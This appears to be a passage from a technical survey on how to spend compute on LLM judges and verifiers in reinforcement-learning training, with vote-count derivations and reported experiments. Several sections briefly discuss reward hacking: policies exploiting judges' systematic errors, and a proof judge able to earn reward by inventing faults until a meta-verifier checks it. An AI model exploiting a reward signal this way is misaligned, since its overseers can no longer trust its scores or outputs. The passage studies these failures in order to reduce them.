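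A full run took about 130 million output tokens per question, or roughly $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping answers that did badly in their first ten checks reduced this to about $200, and using the smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks reduced it to $12. The version with the smaller judge costs about as much as 500 votes, but it clearly beat 1,000 votes on two of the four test sets, solving 7 of the 15 AIME problems against 3 and 84 of the 140 puzzles against 73. It did slightly worse than the 1,000 votes on the other two, solving 456 of 500 problems against 460 and 119 of 200 against 120. Each figure comes from a single run.

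These results are compatible with those of Singhi and colleagues, who also found that checking answers works better than generating more of them once the accuracy of voting has levelled off. The two teams differ mainly in which budgets they consider practical.

### One-pass judges

A scalar reward model checks answers with little compute because it generates no text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Scoring 32 answers took 2% as many FLOPs as generating them. Checking each answer once with Heimdall, a generative verifier built from the same 32-billion-parameter model, took over 50% more FLOPs than generating the answers. The gap in time was wider. On one H100, generating the answers took 1,434 seconds, scoring them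 in one pass took 1.66 seconds, and generating two written checks of each took 3,424 seconds.

The small judge lowered accuracy when used alone. On AIME 2025, picking the answer it scored highest was right 60.8% of the time, while voting over the same 32 answers was right 66.6% of the time. The judge helped only in combination with voting. *Weighted voting*, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same final answer, was right 68.8% of the time, and a variant that penalizes rarely reached answers got 69.1%. In plain weighted voting, if three solutions end in 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and one ends in 15 with a score of 0.9, then 12 wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If a second solution with a score of 0.9 also ended in 15, then 15 would win by 1.8 to 1.2.

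At equal compute, these combinations beat Heimdall up to a budget of about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs per problem, enough to generate about 35 unchecked answers. Above that, written checks were better, although Heimdall's scores also took account of how often each answer occurred. With a small budget, it was therefore best to generate many answers and use a judge that needed almost no compute. Written checks became worthwhile once additional answers added little.

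### When more samples make the result worse

Montgomery and colleagues also found that, as the number of answers grew, the results of picking the top-scored one levelled off and could even get worse, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers with very high scores. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse mathematically when this happens. In their model, the answer to a question is a number. A trained predictor makes k random guesses around its best estimate, and a judge scores each guess by its squared distance from the judge's own target, which may differ from the truth. The system then selects a guess, with a *temperature* controlling how strongly it favours high scores. At temperature zero, it always takes the guess closest to the judge's target.

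Suppose the guesses centre on the truth with a standard deviation of 1, and the temperature is zero. A single guess has an average squared error of 1. As k grows, the selected guess moves closer to the judge's target, so the error approaches the squared distance between that target and the truth. If the target is off by 0.5, the error falls steadily towards 0.25. If the target is off by 1, the error drops to about 0.77 with two guesses, then rises to about 0.94 with ten and approaches 1 again. If the target is off by 2, the error eventually approaches 4, which is four times the error of a single unjudged guess.

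In the general case, too, more samples always help if the judge is close enough to the truth, but if it is further off, there is a finite best number of samples, beyond which the error grows. With a perfect judge at temperature zero, the error falls in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of samples, so doubling k cuts the error to a quarter.

A higher temperature limits the damage from a flawed judge, because the system no longer always picks the top-scoring answer. But if the temperature is too high, the choice becomes nearly random and makes little use of the judge's scores. Halder and Pehlevan show that the best temperature lies in between, and that it rises as the judge gets worse.

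Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same effects in language models by having Llama-3-8B answer grade-school mathematics problems and Mistral-7B judge the answers. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of samples and at an intermediate temperature. Giving the judge a more detailed prompt made it more accurate and lowered the best temperature. With a stronger judge that examined each step, the error fell almost steadily as samples were added. Halder and Pehlevan treat these experiments as qualitative support, since answers to word problems are not numbers scattered around a mean.

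### From choosing answers to training on them

Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Gupta and colleagues compared their system with voting only on multiple-choice questions, because free-form mathematical answers would first have needed a step to match equivalent expressions. Essays and research reports have no majority answer to count. The finding that voting beats checking at low budgets is therefore of little use for these tasks, which are the ones where developers most need judges. The one-pass judge of Montgomery and colleagues was useful because votes could outweigh a wrong answer with a very high score. That protection is missing if GRPO uses such a judge's raw scores as rewards on these tasks.

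Selection also requires less from a judge than training does. For selection, a judge only has to rank a correct answer first, so Zhao and colleagues could stop checking answers that scored poorly early on. In GRPO, the scores of bad answers matter too, because they affect every advantage in the group. A judge that finds the best answer and ranks the others at random would be ideal for selection but would give the policy many wrong signals.

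In one respect, training favours checking more than selection does, because the same amount of checking displaces fewer rollouts. A rollout takes 4 units of compute instead of 1 once the update is counted, so the formula becomes S(4 + λV). At λ = 2, eight rollouts with four checks each take 96 units, enough for 24 rollouts with a reward that needs no compute. In selection, eight answers with four checks each take 72 units, enough for 72 unchecked answers. Four checks therefore triple the compute per rollout in training but multiply the compute per answer by nine in selection.

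However, a judge's errors do more harm in training than when choosing among answers from a fixed model. In the model of Halder and Pehlevan, the guesses always come from the same distribution, and a developer can limit the damage by sampling less. In training, if the judge's target is off by 2, each update would shift the centre of the guesses towards that target, and after enough updates the error would approach 4 even with only two samples per step. A smaller group would slow the drift but not prevent it. The exponents that Singhi and colleagues fitted do not account for this drift, because they describe how to pick an answer from a model that stays the same, so they may understate the value of accurate checks in training.

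### Allocating rollouts when scoring is free

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied the other side of the budget, asking how to allocate rollouts in training when scoring costs nothing. They spent about 120,000 hours of H200 GPU time training models on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward of 0 or 1. They defined the budget as the total number of rollouts:

C = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates

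With small groups of rollouts per problem, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Larger groups needed more compute to make early progress but reached higher accuracy. The best number of rollouts per problem therefore rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. For Qwen2.5-7B on problems that it initially solved in 30 to 60% of attempts, the limit was about 512, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further improvement. The limit was lower on problems that it initially solved in at most about 6% of attempts, and also varied with the base model and the size of the training set. The number of problems per update had little effect within a moderate range, as long as training remained stable.

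For a single problem, theory favours more updates over larger groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute the better results from larger groups to interference, where an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. Even on the easier set, the policy ended training almost unable to solve some problems that it had often solved at the start. With 128 rollouts per problem instead of 8, at the same total compute, the policy improved more evenly across problems.

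The benefit of larger groups also depended on difficulty. They mainly increased the share of easier problems that the policy solved in all four attempts, and the share of harder problems that it solved at least once. Very large groups wasted compute on the hard set because many problems produced no correct rollout and so gave the policy nothing to learn from. Smaller groups worked better there, with more updates on the problems the policy sometimes solved.

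Using compute for a judge would change this allocation. In the example above, four checks triple the compute needed for each rollout, so a fixed budget covers a third as many rollouts. Since smaller groups work better with smaller rollout budgets, a developer who adds checks should probably reduce the number of rollouts per problem as well as the number of updates. This assumes that the pattern also holds when rewards contain errors, which Cheng and colleagues did not test.

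Hard problems may be an exception, because a judge could replace some of the rollouts. With a reward of 0 or 1, it may take hundreds of rollouts to get the first useful signal. A judge that gives partial credit can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when every final answer in the group is wrong. The policy can then learn from a small group, provided the partial credit reflects real progress towards a solution.

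## Sampling the judge more than once

In the training example above, checking each rollout four times tripled the compute it needed. How much those checks make the reward more accurate depends on the kind of error the judge makes. Suppose an answer deserves a 6, and a reasoning judge scores it four times, giving 8, 7, 9 and 8. With more scores, the average would settle near 8, the judge's long-run score for that answer. Averaging removes the scatter around 8, which is *random error*, but not the two-point gap between 8 and 6, which is *systematic error*.

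In GRPO, a judge's systematic errors do harm only when they vary from answer to answer, as when the judge overrates long answers. Extra votes may even help the policy learn these errors, because they remove noise that would partly hide them. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), correcting a judge's systematic error requires human-labelled examples.

### How far averaging can go

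Let σ² be the variance of a single verdict's error across many answers, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two verdicts on the same answer. The average of m verdicts then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

When all the votes come from one judge, ρ is the share of the error variance that is systematic. More votes shrink only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The table shows the remaining variance as a percentage of the variance with one vote.

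| Correlation ρ | 2 votes | 4 votes | 8 votes | 32 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The random part of the variance equals the systematic part at (1 − ρ)/ρ votes. At ρ = 0.2 that takes four votes, and going from 8 votes to 32 removes only another 7.5% of the original variance. At ρ = 0.5 the two parts are equal with a single vote.

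In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured ρ by sampling judges repeatedly on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs of answers. For judges from the Qwen3 family, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972, so no number of votes could remove more than 6% of the error variance. The smallest Qwen3 judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, picked the better answer 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For judges from the MiniMax M2 series, ρ was between 0.664 and 0.706, so voting could remove at most about a third of the variance.

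Random error also varies widely between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the median question had only 4 to 6%, and eight of the 29 had more than 20%. It took 11 votes, on average, to reproduce the 50-vote majority with 95% probability, though that majority can itself be wrong. These figures probably overstate random error in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, which added some disagreement from position bias.

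### The best number of votes per rollout

Every extra vote uses compute that could have gone towards another rollout. Suppose generating a rollout and learning from it costs c_policy, each verdict costs c_judge, and the budget for a prompt is B. A developer can then afford n rollouts with m verdicts each, where

n × (c_policy + m × c_judge) = B

Let σ_R² be the variance in quality between rollouts, and σ_J² the variance between the judge's repeated scores of the same rollout. If the judge's errors are purely random, the average score of the group has a variance of

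(σ_R² + σ_J²/m) / n

GRPO uses this average as its baseline, and its variance serves here as a simple stand-in for the noise in an update. Substituting for n gives

(σ_R² + σ_J²/m) × (c_policy + m × c_judge) / B

Multiplied out, this contains two terms that depend on m. One, m × σ_R² × c_judge, grows with the number of votes, and the other, σ_J² × c_policy / m, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of votes is

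m* = (σ_J / σ_R) × √(c_policy / c_judge)

For example, a reward of 0 or 1 on a problem that the policy solves half the time has σ_R² = 0.25. Suppose the judge's repeated scores have σ_J² = 0.16, so σ_J/σ_R = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The best number of votes is then 0.8 × √4 = 1.6 if a rollout takes as much compute as four verdicts, and 0.8 × √25 = 4 if it takes as much as 25. The table shows how much worse other numbers of votes are than the best whole number.

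| Votes per rollout | Extra variance if a rollout costs 4 verdicts | Extra variance if a rollout costs 25 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 27% |
| 2 | best | 6% |
| 4 | 17% | best |
| 8 | 64% | 6% |
| 32 | 364% | 73% |

A single vote is nearly as good as two when rollouts are cheap, while large numbers of votes are wasteful in both cases.

The FLOP counts from the earlier worked example give realistic ratios of rollout compute to verdict compute. With a policy and judge of 8 billion parameters each, a rollout takes 128 trillion FLOPs and a verdict takes 56 trillion, so the best number of votes is 1.2. If the software caches the judge's reading, each rollout takes a fixed 168 trillion FLOPs, including one reading, and each verdict adds only 16 trillion. The best number then rises to 2.6, or to 4.7 if the judge is also a quarter of the size. Google DeepMind used eight votes per rollout in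 a debate experiment, which would be the best number with these variances only if a rollout took 100 times as much compute as a verdict.

The budget B does not appear in the formula for m*, so a larger budget should increase the number of rollouts and leave the number of votes unchanged. Singhi and colleagues found that checks per answer should grow with the budget, but they were selecting one answer from a pool, where each additional wrong answer is another that the judge could mistake for a correct one.

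Survey statisticians use this calculation in *two-stage sampling*. To estimate a national average, a surveyor visits some schools and interviews some pupils at each. Travelling to another school costs more than interviewing another pupil, so it is worth interviewing several pupils per school, and more if pupils at the same school differ widely. In our case, rollouts correspond to schools and verdicts to pupils.

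In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) apply a similar breakdown of variance to benchmark scores. They count only judge calls toward the budget, not the compute used to generate answers, and prove that each call should then go to a new answer. The formula gives the same result, since m* falls below one as c_policy approaches zero.

### What the derivation leaves out

The formula assumes that the judge has no systematic error. More votes do not shrink such an error, and more rollouts do not remove it if the policy can learn to exploit it.

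The formula also leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts are equally good and the judge scores them 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.70. The advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, so random error alone produces a full-sized update. Averaging four votes per rollout would typically halve both the differences between the scores and their standard deviation, so the advantages would stay about as large. Extra votes help when the rollouts differ in quality, because they make the better ones more likely to score higher.

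Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, skip this division. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of the update itself for Dr. GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO. With n rollouts and a success rate of p, this variance is proportional to p(1 − p) and falls roughly as 1/n. That supports the σ_R²/n part of the formula, but the paper's rewards come from a program, so it has no equivalent of σ_J².

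Finally, the formula accounts only for how a rollout makes an average more precise, but an extra rollout may also find a solution that the others missed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, larger groups had this benefit with enough compute, even on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), performance on one task rose from 0.17 with eight rollouts per prompt to 0.65 with 64. The judge's capacity limited how many rollouts were practical, and extra votes would have lowered that limit further. For these reasons, m* is probably closer to an upper limit than a target when a judge has large systematic errors.

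### DeepSeek-GRM

The main attempt to build a judge for repeated sampling is DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. It is a 27-billion-parameter generative judge based on Google's Gemma-2. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it writes *principles*, which are criteria for judging answers to that prompt. It then writes a critique of the answers based on these principles and gives each answer a whole-number score, by default from 1 to 10.

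The developers first fine-tuned the model on sampled judgements, discarding those that disagreed with the known preference, along with prompts that the judge always got right. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of +1 when the judge scored the best answer highest and −1 when it did not. This reward favoured principles that led to correct scores. Without principles, the finished judge's average score on four test sets fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

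To use more compute, the developers sample several judgements in parallel, shuffling the order of the answers each time, and add up each answer's scores. Suppose three judgements score one answer 7, 6 and 8 and another 7, 7 and 6. The first judgement alone would be a tie, but the totals are 21 and 20. Each judgement also contains its own principles, so the scores can reflect different considerations.

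A second model, a scalar *meta reward model*, predicts whether each judgement is correct, and only the highest-rated half of the judgements count towards the vote total.

| Judgements sampled | Average score, all votes | Average score, filtered votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Increasing the number of votes from 8 to 32 added only 0.4 points, about what the variance formula predicts for correlated votes. Filtering eight votes added 1.4 points, and reading the judgements takes much less time than writing 24 more. The filter was trained to detect incorrect judgements, so it can remove some systematic error that voting would keep.

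The gain from voting also looks larger than it is, because the single judgement in the table is a random sample. When the same judge always picked its most likely next token, one judgement scored 69.9. Eight votes scored 0.7 points higher than that, and 32 votes scored 1.1 higher. Going from one sampled vote to eight added 2.7 points for DeepSeek-GRM, but only 0.6 for a more conventional judge that the developers trained from the same base model with as much of the same data and settings as possible. This suggests that DeepSeek-GRM's method did make voting more useful.

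Liu, Wang and colleagues also report that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well on the Reward Bench test set as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version. They present this as evidence that sampling can replace model size. But the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, activates only 37 billion parameters per token, so if the judgements are equally long, 32 from the smaller judge take about 23 times as many FLOPs as one from the larger. The smaller judge needs much less memory, which may matter more to some developers. None of these experiments used DeepSeek-GRM's scores to train a policy.

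### Giving more votes to uncertain answers

If repeated scores vary widely for some answers and hardly at all for others, giving every answer the same number of votes wastes compute. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes allocating votes in proportion to the variance of each answer's scores. The algorithm first samples every answer equally often to estimate its variance, then repeatedly gives the next vote to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to votes received. It uses a cautious upper estimate of the variance so that an answer whose first few scores happened to agree still gets enough votes.

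They tested it on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small models had scored each answer 30 times for each of four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the algorithm drew its votes from these stored scores. With GPT-4.1 nano judging helpfulness, the largest error on any answer was 0.413 points after 50,000 votes distributed equally and 0.265 after the same number distributed adaptively. With equal distribution, the largest error was still 0.291 after 100,000 votes.

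Saha and colleagues conclude that the method needs about half as many votes for the same worst-case error. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations of model and quality. In the other four, 50,000 adaptively allocated votes did better than 50,000 equally allocated votes but worse than 100,000 equally allocated votes.

The method would need changes before it could help in GRPO. Its first stage alone used about 20 votes per answer, many more than m*. Each rollout in training is new, so the judge has no earlier scores of it to learn from. The method also aims to minimize the largest error, whereas every score in a GRPO group affects the update.

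Allocating votes in proportion to variance gives the same average squared error as allocating them equally. Suppose two answers have score variances of 0.1 and 0.9, and the budget is 20 votes. With 10 votes each, the errors are 0.01 and 0.09, an average of 0.05. Allocating in proportion to variance gives the answers 2 and 18 votes, and both errors are 0.05. The average error is lowest when votes are allocated in proportion to the *standard deviation*. The answers then get 5 and 15 votes, and the errors are 0.02 and 0.06, an average of 0.04.

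### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

An answer-only judge can provide the benefit of many votes in a single pass, because the probability-weighted score described earlier equals the average of an unlimited number of sampled scores. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes-or-no verdict as a one-bit reduction of the judge's probabilities, which discards most of the information needed to rank answers.

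Taking the most likely score also discards information. A judge that puts 70% probability on a score of 7 and 30% on 8 has the same most likely score as one that puts 70% on 7 and 30% on 3, but their average scores are 7.3 and 5.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument for using the average.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B graded answers on a 9-point scale without writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3%. Much of the gain came from the 35% of cases where the two answers had the same most likely score, because the averages could still distinguish many of those pairs.

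The method works much less well for reasoning judges. Once a judge has written its reasoning, it usually puts nearly all the probability on one verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), across 279 verdicts that followed written reasoning, the judge's median probability for its own verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the judge writes, so averaging over it requires sampling several complete chains of thought. Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that asking for an explanation first usually made numerical scores less accurate, but their judges were 2024 models that wrote only a brief explanation rather than a long chain of thought.

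Reading probabilities can fail even without a reasoning step, because the judge's response may not start with its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, told judges to answer with a single character. On one test set, three Qwen3 models would have started with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a verdict from the first token on those pairs nearly always favoured the answer shown first, and 90% of the forced verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places, compared with 48% when the judges could write freely.

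Overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions, since the judges were close to guessing on these pairs. As a remedy, Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token when it is a verdict and letting the judge continue writing only when it is not. This avoided 85.5% of the generation. When the judge started with a verdict, it later switched to the opposite one at most 5.5% of the time.

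### Mixing different judges

Averaging over several models can remove errors that are systematic in one of them but not in the others. How much this helps depends again on ρ, now the correlation between the errors of different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts it into a number of independent votes with a formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

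effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges, and the formula is the earlier variance formula rearranged. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 2.6.

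The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the members' errors were correlated. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because people disagreed to a moderate or high degree on two thirds of the examples.

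Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the most accurate judges had the most strongly correlated errors. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, although the models come from three companies. Ten less accurate judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.21 on a larger set of pairs. The table uses Kish's formula to compare these panels with repeated samples from one judge.

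| Source of the votes | Correlation of errors | Worth of three votes | Worth of unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 judge, sampled repeatedly | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| One MiniMax judge, sampled repeatedly | 0.66–0.71 | 1.2–1.3 | 1.4–1.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kohli's nine judges | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges from small open models | 0.21 | 2.1 | 4.8 |

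The studies used different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, three different models appear to provide more independent information than three samples from one. Using different models also takes more compute, because each must read the answer separately. In the worked example, three verdicts from one judge with caching take 88 trillion FLOPs, and three from different judges of the same size take 168 trillion. Training the same model twice adds little. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a judge that differed only in its random seed, the panel gained 0.11 effective votes.

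A panel with more independent judges can be less accurate than a smaller panel of stronger ones. Adding five small open judges to six leading ones doubled the effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. On a set of safety judgements, where the leading models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate of all, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three strongest.

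Shared errors seem to be increasing as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and this rate was higher for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a similarity measure that also accounts for the probabilities models assign to each option.

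Goel and colleagues also had nine judges grade the free-form answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Developers often take the judge and the policy from the same family, and such a judge is likely to reward the mistakes it would make itself.

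When several judges score one GRPO group, each judge should score every rollout. Otherwise, a rollout that happened to get a lenient judge would receive a higher advantage than an equally good one that got a strict judge. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges, so that each answer gets one verdict. That works for a benchmark score because differences in the judges' strictness cancel out in the final average.

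The experiments with ensembles in reinforcement learning itself are older and used scalar reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), trained policies on the combined scores of several reward models. The ensembles reduced reward hacking compared with a single reward model, and worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained because the policy learned to exploit errors that all the members made.

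## Training a judge to reason, and reusing the compute that took

Extra votes and judges use more evaluator compute on every rollout, whereas training a judge takes compute once and can make each later verdict more accurate at the same length. The training requires a source of good judgements, which can be checks that a model wrote while it had access to a solution, the output of a stronger judge, or knowledge of which verdict was right.

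### Fine-tuning on written checks

Zhang and colleagues set the pattern with their generative verifiers. Human-written checks are expensive, so they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks of solutions to grade-school problems. They discarded checks that reached the wrong verdict, but a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so many badly reasoned checks would survive this filter alone. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution, which was any model-written solution with the correct final answer, to make errors in the other solution easier to point out. They then fine-tuned Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to reproduce the remaining checks without seeing the reference.

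When the 9-billion-parameter judge chose among Gemini's solutions, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, which were not in the judge's training data, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%. The small judges also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro when it was prompted to do the same job with the same number of votes. They probably did better because Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote their training checks but none when it was judging.

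### Copying a stronger judge

A stronger judge can supply training data where there is no reference solution. *How2Everything* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to judge whether how-to instructions contain a failure, using GPT-5's labels for 73,000 outputs from a range of models. On a separate set, the fine-tuned model agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of human raters 80.5% of the time. This kind of training does not correct the stronger judge's mistakes.

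### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

*Reward Reasoning Model* uses GRPO to train the judge. The judge reads two answers and writes several judgements. Each judgement scores +1 if it picks the answer known to be better and −1 if it doesn't. The update then makes the reasoning behind correct judgements more likely, so the judge needs no examples of good reasoning.

The training set had about 420,000 pairs. For 180,000 of them, the developers paired a right and a wrong response to a question with a checkable answer. They also trained answer-only judges from the same base models on the same data, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than most comparisons do. The table gives accuracy on parts of RewardBench.

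| Judge | Reasoning questions | Safety | Hard chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answer-only | 79.5% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 80.2% |
| 7B, reasoning | 90.0% | 80.7% | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| 32B, answer-only | 90.9% | 89.5% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| 32B, reasoning | 98.3% | 90.7% | 81.1% | 91.2% |

Nearly all the benefit was on reasoning questions. The smaller judge got worse at safety and the larger one at hard chat, so someone scoring ordinary conversation could use the extra tokens and gain nothing. The developers also used the 32-billion-parameter judge to train a policy on questions without answers. They compared each of eight rollouts with four random opponents. This takes 32 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once.

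Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the judges in *J1* on only 22,000 pairs of answers, all synthetic. For chat prompts, a model produced the worse answer by distorting the instruction and answering the distorted version. For mathematics, the worse answer was one that did not match the known result. They compared their 70-billion-parameter judge with its base model and with a version of the same base that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 chains of thought from R1, its much larger reasoning model. Those chains contained general reasoning rather than judgements in particular.

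| Judge | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no further training | 65.7% | 69.5% | 48.6% |
| The same, trained to copy R1's reasoning | 71.1% | 80.8% | 46.0% |
| The same, trained with J1's reinforcement learning | 72.9% | 82.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 76.5% | 88.6% | 68.9% |

Copying brought most of the gain on the first two tests and none on JudgeBench, where a verdict counts only if the judge is right with the answers shown in both orders. J1 also improved mostly on questions with right answers. On human preferences between chat responses, the 70-billion-parameter judge improved only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The synthetic chat pairs may be part of the reason, since it is easier to notice that an answer addresses a different instruction than to tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

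The reward can also discourage a judge from favoring an answer because of its position. When the 8-billion-parameter judge was rewarded only for being right in both orders, swapping the answers reversed 28.7% of its verdicts on PPE Correctness, down from 36.8%. Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, and rewarded it when the better answer got the higher score.

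The length of the reasoning settled at about 500 tokens for most pairwise judges and 300 to 400 for the pointwise one. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's overall PPE accuracy from 55.5% to 59.8%. Sampling the trained judge 32 times and taking the majority vote added 1.5 points but required generating 32 times as much text for every pair.

### A judge that helps to label its own training data

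All these recipes need a source of correct verdicts. For mathematical proofs, these become harder to get as the policy improves, because the remaining errors are subtle and experts take longer to find them. In the later stages of training, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the experts with many passes by the judge.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Reinforcement learning then trained the judge to list a proof's faults before grading it. The judge's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the mathematician's.

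A judge could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, on expert ratings of the first judge's analyses. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct grade with wholly invented faults earns nothing. The meta-verifier's average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the judge was rewarded for high ratings from the meta-verifier, these ratings are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

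With both judges in place, the team could label new proofs automatically:

1. The judge analyses a proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest grade that any analysis gave, that grade becomes the label. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

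The paper gives n, m and k only as symbols, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose one pass has a 10% chance of finding a subtle error. Eight passes then have a 57% chance of finding it at least once, and 64 passes have a 99.9% chance. A majority vote over the 64 would almost always accept the proof, because about 58 of them would miss the error. The procedure must therefore act on errors reported by only a minority of passes, which is dangerous if some of those reports are false. If the judge reports a nonexistent error in 5% of its passes over sound proofs, 96% of sound proofs will get at least one false alarm in 64 passes. The meta-verifier is meant to remove these false alarms, and confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

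Automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. Retraining the judge on these labels can teach it to find errors in one pass that previously took many. But if every pass misses an error, the proof gets a label of 1, and retraining then teaches the judge to accept that error.

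The policy and the judge are versions of one model. In each round, the team trained the judge first, then started the policy from the judge's weights. The policy writes a proof and then assesses it, and the reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. If the proof has a fatal flaw, the policy can still earn 0.24 by correctly reporting it, but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

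The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded its proofs. At test time, the model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses. It then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. In less demanding evaluations, the team used 8 or 32 analyses per proof. The experiments don't include a judge trained only on expert labels, so they don't show how much the automatic labels contributed.

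### When a trained judge pays for itself

Training a judge saves compute overall if the saving on each rollout eventually exceeds the compute for training:

rollouts to break even = training compute / (evaluator compute per rollout before training − after training)

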